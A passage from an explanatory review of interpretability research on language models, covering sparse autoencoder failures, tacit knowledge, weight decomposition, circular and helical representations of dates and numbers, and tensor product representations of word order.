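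Other entries responded to text that their descriptions did not cover. An entry in layer 29, described as "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people at a funeral lowering something, the model produced words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". An entry supposedly about Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals", and one supposedly about climate change was active on over 96 per cent of all tokens.

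Layer 18 had five entries whose descriptions all mentioned coffee. The researchers chose ten words or phrases to suit each description, such as "WiFi" for the entry about café culture. They then checked whether each entry responded most to its own list, and found no clear pattern of this kind. Steering was also hard to control. An entry for tennis changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a low setting, and to tennis only at a higher one.

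Ronge and colleagues chose these cases to show that failures are easy to find, and they had too few resources to estimate how common such failures are. The cases have different causes. The coffin example is mainly a failure of the description. The entry seems to represent the letters "coff", and suppressing it had the effect one would expect if it did. A direction for part of a word is a good discovery for someone trying to find the network's format, though it is a bad surprise for someone who wants to control what a model says about coffee. The five coffee entries are more troubling, because better descriptions might still not explain why the autoencoder divided the subject as it did.

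### What defenders claim for the method now

The method's defenders argue that an autoencoder's list of features can be useful even if it is imperfect. Few of them still claim that the list is complete or the only one possible. Autoencoders have found directions for concepts such as bridges and flattery without being told to look for them, and many of the directions they find change a model's behaviour in the expected way when adjusted. An autoencoder can therefore suggest features that nobody would have thought to test for with a probe.

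Barez and colleagues hold roughly this view and recommend treating the entries as one valid approximate decomposition. They advise researchers to look for findings that recur across designs, to report how stable the entries are, and to check each important entry by intervention. Removing the entry should remove the concept from the model's output, activating it should produce the concept, and neither should affect much else. They think a probe or another supervised method may be more reliable when a researcher already knows which concept she wants.

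The method has continued to develop. Gemma Scope 2 provides JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. Crosscoders are designed to find features shared by several layers, and transcoders to approximate how a layer turns its input into its output. But Barez and colleagues caution that better reconstruction at the same sparsity doesn't reliably make an autoencoder more useful. Many comparisons between designs also don't account for variation between random seeds, so some reported improvements may be smaller than the difference between two runs of the same design.

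That seems reasonable. Interventions and tests on new text can justify trusting an individual entry in the list of features. Claims about the whole list, such as how many features a model has or that none of them concerns deception, need much stronger evidence, which no one has yet produced.

### Knowledge with no feature of its own

In 2024, someone who worked on sparse autoencoders raised a deeper problem in an argument that circulated among safety researchers. The argument was against the "strong feature hypothesis", which is that everything a network represents has its own direction, and that people can understand the meaning of each direction in isolation. If this were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network, and one could check that the network was safe by going through the list.

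The evidence supports a weaker claim, that networks represent many things as directions. More examples wouldn't show that they represent everything that way. The two parts of the strong hypothesis are also independent. A network might use only directions, some of which have no meaning outside the calculation they belong to. In a computer program, for example, a variable that counts the repetitions of a step is essential, but it doesn't stand for anything in the input or output. If a language model had such a variable, reading the passages in which it was most active would probably reveal very little.

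The other part of the argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who denied that a system must contain an explicit statement of everything it knows. Suppose a chess player consults an internal rule about how knights move. She must also know how to apply the rule. If that takes another rule, she must know how to apply that one too, and so on. At some point, she must be disposed to act in the right way without consulting a further rule. Her knowledge is then tacit, meaning it is present in how she works rather than in a rule she consults.

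The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it has searched through thousands of possible continuations. It stores the preference but may not store the reason anywhere. Animals behave in ways that tend to increase their number of descendants, although few, if any, represent that goal. Similarly, a network could act as though it had a goal because of many separate habits, none of which represents the goal, so a search for the goal's direction would fail.

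The networks that add modulo 113 are a simpler case. Their weights encode the fact that numbers wrap around at 113 by placing the numbers at the right angles on each circle. This fact is the same for every input, so no activation vector varies with it. An autoencoder learns from differences between vectors, so it can't have an entry for the wrapping. Researchers discovered the wrapping from the arrangement of all the numbers together.

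Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that language models don't contain anything like AlphaZero's search procedure, and that the features safety researchers care about may well be explicit. The search example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible. Another problem is that if researchers find no understandable features, the network might not use directions, or it might use directions that people can't understand, and current methods may not be able to distinguish these cases. And if "feature" is defined loosely enough, no evidence could count against the hypothesis.

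A clear counterexample would be a mechanism that the network relies on but that nobody can usefully describe as operations on separate directions. Until someone settles the matter, the argument is best taken as a limit on what we can conclude from negative findings. An autoencoder can show that a network represents something explicitly, but a missing entry doesn't show that the network lacks the corresponding knowledge or tendency.

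### Decomposing the weights

If some knowledge is only in how a network processes its vectors, it makes sense to look for it in the weights. In 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Training favours simple components and is meant to ensure that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

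For example, a layer's table of weights with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1) is the sum of a table with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) and a table with rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). For the input (3, 0), the first table alone gives the same output as the full layer, (6, 0), so the second is unnecessary. For the input (0, 3), only the second table is needed. If the network mostly receives inputs of these two kinds, this is a natural way to divide the weights. Many other pairs of tables add up to the same layer, but with most of them, each input would need both.

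This changes what counts as a part of the network. A sparse autoencoder can include a direction that no later layer uses, as long as it helps rebuild the vectors, but a component of the weights has to contribute to what the network does. Such a component doesn't need to correspond to a single direction in any one layer, so the method could in principle find a mechanism whose knowledge is tacit.

The original method was difficult to tune and needed a lot of computation. A successor from the same year, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses smaller components and estimates how much each one matters for a given input. It then randomly removes some or all of the components with low estimated importance, and training penalises any change in the network's output. Both methods recovered known mechanisms in small artificial networks, and later work has begun to apply the approach to small language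 models.

Parameter decomposition still assumes that a sum of simple parts, few of them active at once, is the right way to describe a network's computation. This assumption needs the same scrutiny as the similar one about the network's vectors. Success on small networks is encouraging because researchers already knew the answer, but it doesn't yet show that the weights of a large model divide cleanly, or that two runs would divide them in the same way.

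### Giving the network a simpler format

Researchers can also avoid the search for an unknown format by training a network to use one that is easier to read. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all their weights to be zero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which made it harder to spread one feature across many neurons.

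The researchers could trace how such a model performed simple tasks. In the programming language Python, for example, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for double marks. In one model, one neuron detected quotation marks and another indicated whether they were single or double. A later attention step used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's value, so that the model could produce the matching mark. To check this account, the researchers disabled the rest of the network and confirmed that the small part they had identified could still do the task.

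This explanation is much more complete than a list of directions, but it describes a network that the researchers trained to be explainable. An ordinary model might solve the same problem in a different format. Forcing most weights to be zero also makes training much less efficient, so it isn't yet a practical way to build a leading model. Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse models to ordinary ones by training translations between their activations, which might eventually let researchers use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one.

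Barez and colleagues describe a less drastic approach that adapts an existing model. Researchers freeze a sparse autoencoder and continue training the language model around it, so that the model's activations become sparse sums of the autoencoder's directions while the model keeps most of its ability. A 2026 version trains the two together and pushes the directions to be perpendicular. This makes the features easier to identify, because fewer combinations of directions can produce the same vector. The autoencoder's assumptions then describe the model much better, because the researchers have changed the model to fit them.

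## Formats found for particular quantities in language models

A researcher can pick one quantity, such as the month, and work out how a language model represents it, instead of decomposing everything in a layer at once. She then has a label for every vector and can describe the shape the vectors form precisely enough to test it by intervention. Researchers have done this for dates, numbers and the length of a line of text. Several of the shapes are curves, which has started a dispute about whether a feature is always a direction.

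### Days and months on circles

Two unrelated features take up two dimensions, just as a circle does, so *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) begins by defining a feature that can't be split. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its space divides it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together, and irreducible otherwise. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and the entries in an on/off code for dog breeds are never active together.

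The circle of months is irreducible. December is the only month whose first coordinate is 1, and its second must be 0. If the first coordinate is 0, the second must be 1 or −1. Each coordinate therefore gives information about the other, and both are active for most months. Rotating the axes doesn't change this. Real vectors satisfy such definitions only roughly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores that measure how close a feature comes to splitting in each way.

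To find such features without choosing them beforehand, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder tends to describe a circle with many entries whose directions point to different parts of it, so they grouped entries with similar directions, rebuilt the vectors from one group at a time, and looked at the results in two dimensions. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, one group put the days of the week on a circle in calendar order. Other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, the researchers found circles for days and months.

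They then asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 had the same circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. So a model can arrange the months on a circle without being able to do arithmetic with them.

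For the intervention, the researchers fitted a circle to the vectors at the token for the day. To change Monday to Friday, for example, they replaced the vector for Monday with the average vector over all the questions plus the point on the circle for Friday. The average is the same for every day, so only the point on the circle carried information about the day. In the early layers of both larger models, this changed the answers almost as much as inserting a complete vector from a question about Friday. In Mistral, the researchers also tried points all over the circle's plane, out to twice its radius, and the results indicated that the model determines the day from the angle.

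The plane they had found through the autoencoder also worked, and it depended less on the choice of layer. A circle they fitted directly to the vectors at layer 8 had almost no effect at layer 6, but the autoencoder's plane still worked there.

### Numbers on a helix

The digits of successive whole numbers repeat in cycles, as the days of the week do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on the whole numbers from 0 to 360. For numbers below 100, the vectors varied most along one direction, and their position along it rose roughly in proportion to the number. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into regular waves, and found strong waves that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a period of 100, partly because that wave was also strong and partly because people count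 in base ten.

The formula describes a number a with nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 360° × a ÷ T for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Multiplying these values by a matrix of fitted weights gives an activation vector. If there were only one period, the points would lie on an ordinary helix, circling while climbing steadily. Because there are four, the points go round four circles at different speeds while climbing in one shared direction.

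In this format, a model can add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. The angles for 38 + 47 are as follows.

| Period | 38 | 47 | Sum | What the sum indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | an odd number |
| 5 | 216° | 144° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 288° | 252° | 180° | last digit 5 |
| 100 | 136.8° | 169.2° | 306° | last two digits 85 |

On the circle with period 100, 85 and 86 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so that circle would be enough on its own only if the model could read angles very precisely. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. 85 and 185 fall at the same point on every circle, so only the straight part can separate them.

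To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the one the formula predicted for the right number. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the right answer. Inserting the model's own vector for the right number raised the score by 8.34 at the best layer, and the formula's vector raised it by 7.21. Using the circles without the straight part raised it by 6.83. A standard summary that keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13, and a fit using powers of the number raised it by 3.09.

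With nine values per number, the formula might fit a helix to vectors that don't form one. But when the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no causal effect. They also left some numbers out of the unshuffled fit, and the formula correctly predicted where those numbers would fall. The alphabetical circle of months described earlier would have failed both checks.

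The formula doesn't capture everything the model stores about numbers. For dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, inserting the helix had less effect than inserting the standard summary, so the model probably uses some further structure for those tasks.

Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that GPT-J adds by the clock method. In their account, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum, and later layers convert that into an answer. The vectors at the last token fit the helix for the sum well, but this establishes only the format of the result, not the method that produced it. Small networks that add on circles can reach the same angles in more than one way.

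### Adding months in base ten

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate half a turn, as a model that holds the months on a circle could.

They first looked for where the model combines its two inputs. At each layer, they searched for a small set of directions whose values they could swap between questions with a predictable result. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. At the last token, such swaps worked more than 95 per cent of the time until the neurons of layer 18 had acted. After that, swaps of the starting month mostly failed and swaps of the answer worked, so the model apparently does the addition there. But the months did not form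 a circle there. The starting month was on a circle at its own token, and the answer was reliably on one only in layers 22 to 25.

The researchers then moved the answer between kinds of question. When they inserted the answer from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to reply "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they inserted the answer from "six months after August" into a sum, the model tended to reply 14. Questions whose answer is March gave 3 or 15, depending on whether the count had passed December, so the moved answer still included the extra 12 months.

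This also explains many of the model's mistakes. The model often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but when it answered a months question wrongly, the inserted vector still produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. In those cases the model had computed the correct sum (30 in this example) but failed to convert it into the correct month (June).

A search for directions to swap can find ones that the model doesn't normally use, as happened with the false rule about gender and verbs. Feucht and colleagues had two further kinds of evidence. They fitted circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 to ordinary sums, then used those circles to change the model's answers to questions about months, days and hours. The intervention had to be ten times as large as the natural signal, so the circles alone may not fully control the answers. They also found 28 neurons,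 about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18, that write to these circles. Disabling them reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the vector, which suits the task because adding angles requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. On questions about dates and times, about 17 of the 28 neurons read the two numbers through separate weighted sums. Two neurons tracked only whether the answer was odd or even, and disabling both shifted probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

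When Feucht and colleagues inserted a vector for 14 into a sum, the model sometimes answered 114. The numbers 14 and 114 have the same angle on all six circles, because each period divides 100. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit because months and days never require it.

These findings are compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the starting day or month at its own token. A model that represents August on a circle and then converts it to 8 would respond to that change in the same way as a model that adds months by rotating around the circle. Finding a circle therefore does not prove that the model adds by rotation. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, though, so others, including Mistral 7B, may add months that way.

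### Counting characters along a line

In text with a fixed line width, a writer has to start a new line when the next word doesn't fit. A language model has to predict these line breaks from tokens of different lengths, with no image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a manifold, in this case a curve in a few dimensions.

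Simple geometry suggests why a curve would be better than a straight line. Suppose a model must represent counts from 1 to 150 without moving more than 1 unit from the centre in any plane. On a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are only 0.013 apart, so a little noise would confuse them. If the counts go once around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.042 apart. Adding a second circle, on which the counts go round ten times, increases the distance between neighbours to about 0.42. On the second circle alone, counts that differ by 15 would coincide, but the first circle separates them. An on/off code would separate every pair by 1.41, but it would need 150 dimensions instead of the four that two circles use.

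A curve also lets a later layer use one threshold to pick out a range, such as counts around 75, just as a single cut separated December to February from the other months on the circle. Gurnee and colleagues found families of sparse features that divide up the curve, with each feature covering its own stretch. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that are each active when an animal is in a particular place.

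To calculate how much room is left, the model has to compare the count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads do this by "twisting" the curves. An attention head applies one table of weights to the current vector and another to each earlier vector, then measures how closely the results line up. Suppose the model puts both the count and the line width on a circle, at 2 degrees per character. An 80-character line width is then at 160 degrees. If a head's weights turn the count forward by 10 degrees, the two line up exactly at a count of 75, when five characters are left.

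One such head would give only a rough estimate, because a cosine hardly changes near its peak. This head's score would be 1 with five characters left and 0.999 with six. A head that turned the count by 40 degrees would score 0.866 and 0.883 for the same two cases, a much larger difference. Several heads that turn the count by different angles could measure the remaining space more precisely than any one of them.

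Finally, the model decides whether to break the line. According to Gurnee and colleagues, it represents the estimates it needs at right angles, so that a straight boundary separates the cases where the line should break from those where it shouldn't. For example, if the room left varied in one direction and the length of the next word in another, a later layer could subtract the room left from the word's length and start a new line whenever the result was positive. The researchers confirmed their account with interventions and also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, which they call visual illusions.

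### Between the days of the week

If a quantity lies on a curve, an engineer should presumably change it by moving the vector along that curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared this with the usual method of moving the vector in a straight line. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about days, months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the vectors at layer 28, then drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a similar curve through the probabilities the model gave to each answer.

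Moving a vector along the curve from Monday to Thursday took the model's most likely answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that weren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated token became more likely than any day. On average, the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far from the model's normal range with the straight line as with the curve. A reverse search for vectors that would produce a smooth sequence of outputs found paths that followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, though for ages the match was only moderate.

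Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, where the vectors largely determine the output. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the vectors along a similar curve at layer 2 of the same model, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The response of the later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days. Earlier work had found that the vectors a model normally produces tend to lie in regions where small changes have little effect. Gupta and colleagues found seven such regions in the plane of the weekdays, one at each day, extending inwards and outwards like spokes.

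Gupta and colleagues then looked for sentences that would put a vector between two days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" on a day shifts the vector slightly towards the day before, and "very late" towards the day after, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but those for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size.

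The researchers got clearer evidence by asking the model to complete "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moving the vector for Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represents the time of day, but not as a position between two days.

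Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved the vector towards the centre along one day's spoke, so they didn't fill the gaps either. In excerpts from the web, the vectors for each day were widely scattered. The researchers then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven vectors. This removed most of the scatter and left seven clusters.

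Gupta and colleagues found that the shortest closed path through the seven averages visits the days in calendar order. Seven points can form a loop in 360 different orders, so this is unlikely to be an accident. But the curve between the points comes from how the researchers drew it, and the model doesn't seem to use it, at least for days. That conclusion is limited because the model has a separate output token for each day, which accounts for part of the step pattern, though not all of it. Days are also discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might give a different result.

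### Directions or manifolds

Barez and colleagues cite work by Engels, Feucht, Wurgaft and their colleagues as evidence against the strong claim that every concept has its own direction. They also cite *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias and colleagues, 2025). Gupta and colleagues cite the same paper as one of several studies that recover relationships between places or times from a model's activations.

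These results are only limited evidence against linear representation, because a circle needs more than one direction but can still be one part of a sum. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this looser sense, and propose that vectors are sums of features with one or more dimensions. The small networks that stored position as magnitude are a more serious exception, because no linear probe can read the later letters from them.

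Defenders of directions can also describe the curve itself as a set of directions. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, an autoencoder can use a small group of directions that spans the curve's space, or it can tile the curve with many directions that each cover a short stretch. If the directions tile a circle evenly, the worst error is about 26 per cent of the radius with twelve directions and 9 per cent with 36. Since more tiles always give a better fit, a good reconstruction can't show that the model itself uses tiles.

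A better test is whether a formula fitted to some values predicts the others. If each number's direction were unrelated to the others, knowing the directions for most numbers would not help predict the rest. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula did predict the representations of numbers left out of the fit, so a list of separate directions misses a real relationship between them.

The gaps between values also help show whether a curve represents a continuous quantity or a set of separate states. If the quantity is continuous, some inputs should produce vectors in the gaps, and moving a vector into a gap should produce intermediate behaviour. If the vectors gather at a few points and the output changes in steps, the values are better described as separate states. On this evidence, the days of the week are seven separate states arranged in a circle.

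The arrangement could still matter if later layers apply one operation to all the values at once. The attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku appear to do this when they twist the whole curve of character counts. If a later layer instead had a separate connection for each tile, removing one tile would disrupt the operation only for that tile's stretch of counts. Gurnee and colleagues argue for describing character counts both as tiles and as a curve. That seems right, since the tiles are useful for finding the curve, while the twist is much easier to describe as an operation on the curve than as thousands of connections between tiles.

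Wurgaft and colleagues make a stronger claim for manifolds, suggesting that positions along a curve are the right units for causal experiments. They also suggest that fitting the curve to natural vectors helps rule out the overly flexible maps that can match any algorithm to any network. The fit restricts the map at the points where there are vectors, but Gupta and colleagues' results show that with only seven such points, most of the curve may pass through places the model never uses.

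### Quantities whose shape could be guessed

Days, months, numbers, letters and ages all have an order that researchers already knew. This let them test precise predictions, but it also makes these cases an unfair sample of what models represent. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they used known relationships between the values to fit their curves, and that the answers in their tasks were values of the quantity being studied. They expect abstract concepts such as refusal, flattery and persuasion to be harder. Nobody knows which refusals should be neighbours, or whether refusals lie on a curve at all.

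One experiment partly avoids the problem. Researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long list of words visited on a random walk across it. The model's vectors came to form a curved sheet with the same layout as the grid. Moving a vector along one direction of the sheet changed the row of the predicted words and left the column almost unchanged. The model can't have learned this arrangement of words from its training data, so the experiment shows that a model can form a new shape. But the researchers already knew the layout, so it doesn't show that anyone could discover an unknown one.

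Of these studies, Engels and colleagues' search through GPT-2's autoencoder came closest to an unbiased sample. They scored 1,000 groups of entries on how hard each was to split into smaller features. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The scores therefore pick out real circles, but many other groups scored as high or higher, and the researchers could interpret few of them. They couldn't tell whether the others were meaningless, had shapes in more than two dimensions, or represented something that people wouldn't recognise.

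## Replacing activations with a stated format

Kantamneni and Tegmark inserted the vector that their helix formula predicted for a number into GPT-J, and it worked nearly as well as the model's own vector. Researchers can run the same test on a whole list or sentence. They write the suspected format as an equation, generate activation vectors from it, replace the network's own vectors with these, and check whether the network still works. The substitution discards everything the equation leaves out, so if the network still gives the right answers, it didn't need the discarded information for that task. A probe doesn't show this, because it can succeed by reading a small part of a vector and ignoring the rest.

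### The binding problem

An equation for sentences has to represent word order. Simply adding the vectors for the words loses it, so "cats chase dogs" gets the same vector as "dogs chase cats", and 4 − 7 gets the same vector as 7 − 4. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem and usually study it in the brain, which must somehow tie each piece of information to the right place.

One solution keeps plain addition but gives every combination of word and position its own direction, so cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are unrelated features. With 50,000 words and 100 positions, a network would need 5 million directions and would have to learn to represent "cats" separately for each position. McCoy and colleagues therefore think language models are unlikely to work this way, though a small network with few words might.

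### Multiplying fillers by roles

In 1987 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a different solution, the tensor product representation. Each filler (a word) has a vector f and each role (a position) has a vector r. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every entry of f by every entry of r, which gives a table of products written f ⊗ r. We then add the tables for all the filler-role pairs.

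For example, let "cats" be (2, 1) and "dogs" be (1, 3), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (1, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" is

cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object
= [2 0; 1 0] + [1 1; 3 3]
= [3 1; 4 3],

where the semicolon separates the two rows of the table. "Dogs chase cats" comes out as [3 2; 4 1], so the two sentences now differ. With plain addition, both would have been (3, 4).

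We can also recover the words, a step called unbinding. To find the subject, we need a vector that gives 1 when multiplied by the subject role and 0 when multiplied by the object role. The vector (1, −1) does this, since 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1 and 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Applying it to each row of the table for "cats chase dogs" gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, which is (2, 1), the vector for "cats". The vector (0, 1) recovers the object in the same way and gives (1, 3), the vector for "dogs". Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, and it often works well even when one is.

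A real network has no reason to store such a table entry by entry. McCoy and colleagues therefore add a table of weights W and a constant b, which turn the products into a vector of the right size and may stretch, rotate and shift it:

activation vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

### Lists of letters

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. Their simplest case is a recurrent network that reverses lists of one to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder reads the list and produces a single vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector. The researchers trained ten copies of the network, and all ten reversed new lists perfectly, so the vector must hold every letter and its position.

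They then fitted the equation to the encoder's vectors, choosing W, b, and a vector for each letter and each role to bring the equation's output as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, they gave the decoder the equation's vectors for lists not used in the fit, and counted an answer as correct only if every letter was right.

The researchers had to choose the roles beforehand. They tried five schemes, shown here for the letter M in the list Q M Z C.

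| Role scheme | Role of M | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | third from last | 6 |
| Two-sided | second from the left and third from the right | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| No positions | present | 1 |

With two-sided roles, the decoder's accuracy was at least 99.98 per cent in all ten copies. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles did badly. This makes sense for a network that reverses lists, because the first letter of the output is the last letter of the input. The scheme without positions also failed, as expected for a task that depends on order.

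The researchers repeated this with three tasks: copying, reversing, and interleaving, which takes letters alternately from the two ends. They used four kinds of network: a multi-layer perceptron (which processes the whole list at once), the recurrent network, a transformer, and a "bottleneck" transformer. An ordinary transformer produces one vector per letter, so each vector may need to hold only that letter and its position. In the bottleneck version, the decoder has access to only one vector, which has to hold the whole list. Two-sided roles gave an average accuracy above 99 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and network, and 97.3 per cent for the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists.

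The equation's flexibility doesn't explain these results, although an equation with enough adjustable numbers might fit almost anything. The neighbour scheme has 35 times as many roles as the two-sided one but did worse in every combination. Its one handicap is that it can't distinguish certain lists with repeated letters, such as A A B A A A and A A A B A A. The left-to-right and right-to-left schemes don't have this problem and have six roles each, yet their accuracies often differed widely.

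McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task that doesn't depend on the order of the input. The scheme without positions now worked reasonably well, but the fits were looser overall. The best scheme reached 97.9 per cent for the perceptron and only 87.1 per cent for the ordinary transformer, so either these networks bind letters to positions less consistently or none of the schemes matched the roles they use.

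### Full stops in language models

A language model doesn't pack a sentence into a single vector for a decoder, so McCoy and colleagues studied the vectors for full stops in seven models, at five layers of each. The full stop comes after all the words, and earlier studies had found that its vector carries information about the whole sentence. For each layer, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector. They then gave each network vectors from the equation.

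The reader correctly reconstructed every sentence such as "The spy helped the poet" from both the models' own vectors and the equation's. For lists of three to five nouns, two-sided roles did about as well as the models' own vectors. A scheme that used the preceding word as each word's role did much worse, even though it had 301 roles and the two-sided scheme had 12.

When sentences had more varied grammar, the reader surprisingly reconstructed more of them from the equation's vectors than from the model's own. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 96 per cent and 71 per cent. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors follow the format only approximately. They argue that the reader learned to rely on the format and did better when it received a cleaner version.

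That is plausible, but the 96 per cent should be treated with caution because the researchers gave the equation the correct words and positions, so it could restore details that had become faint in the model's own vector. A high score therefore shows that the reader can use the format, but not that any particular vector holds the whole sentence clearly.

It also helps to measure how much of the vector the equation accounts for. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted the same equation to small recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers. The equation explained 94 per cent of the variance in the vectors. The decoders gave the right answer 99.97 per cent of the time when they received its output, so the missing 6 per cent hardly affected their accuracy. For full stops in three large language models, the equation explained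 more than 60 per cent of the variance.

The remainder in the language models probably isn't random. The sentences all had the form "the actor will see the chef", with only the subject, verb and object changing, so those three words determine each vector. Apart from fitting error, whatever a sum over the three roles misses must depend on particular combinations of words. The model might, for example, represent a chef seen by an actor slightly differently from a chef seen by a linguist. The equation can't describe such effects, and a model may well need them for ordinary text.

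### Replacing the input throughout a large model

A more basic weakness of the experiments on full stops is that the reader was a new network, which could have learned to use a format that the language model itself ignores. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a larger test on GPT-OSS alone and let the model produce the answers.

The experiment used six tasks from four areas: arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting an English sentence (into the passive, into the present tense or as a question). For each question, the equation's vectors replaced GPT-OSS's own at all 25 layers and at every token whose vector could differ between questions. Only the instructions and worked examples, which were always the same, kept their original vectors. GPT-OSS then had to write its answer from the equation's vectors.

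In the most successful scheme, each token's vector holds that token and all the earlier ones, with roles suited to the task. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" would contain "The", "spy" and "helped", and the role of "spy" would be "subject noun, as stored at the verb". With this scheme, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse, so the vectors seem to combine information from several words.

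In five of the six tasks, the best scheme also had the most roles. The exception was syllogisms, where the best scheme had 1,772 roles and a two-sided scheme had 1,956. In the Python task, a scheme with 99 roles also slightly outperformed one with 1,329, so the number of roles can't fully explain which schemes did best. But the two-sided scheme was only slightly behind in the three language tasks, and that narrow gap is by itself weak evidence that GPT-OSS stores grammatical positions instead of places in a sequence.

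McCoy and colleagues call their equation interpretable, and a person can understand how its parts combine. Its contents are much less interpretable. For GPT-OSS, W turns 5,000 products into 2,880 numbers, so it has 14.4 million entries at each layer, and nobody has explained them individually.

### Editing one part of a sentence

If a vector really is a sum of bound pairs, a researcher should be able to remove one pair and add another. For a list of letters,

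vector for Q M Z − (Z in third place) + (U in third place) = vector for Q M U.

The starting vector comes from the network, and the two terms in brackets come from the equation. The edit usually changes every number in the vector, so it doesn't require any one neuron to store the third letter. Such edits worked almost perfectly on the small networks that hold a whole list in one vector.

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time. In the Python task, edits that changed which function the program called succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

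They could also change a word's role without changing the word. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to the subject worked 98 per cent of the time, and moving a whole prepositional phrase worked 89 per cent of the time. Editing the vector for a word's own token was usually enough to replace the word, but moving a word worked substantially less often unless they edited later tokens too. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mainly at its own token and to spread information about sentence structure over several.

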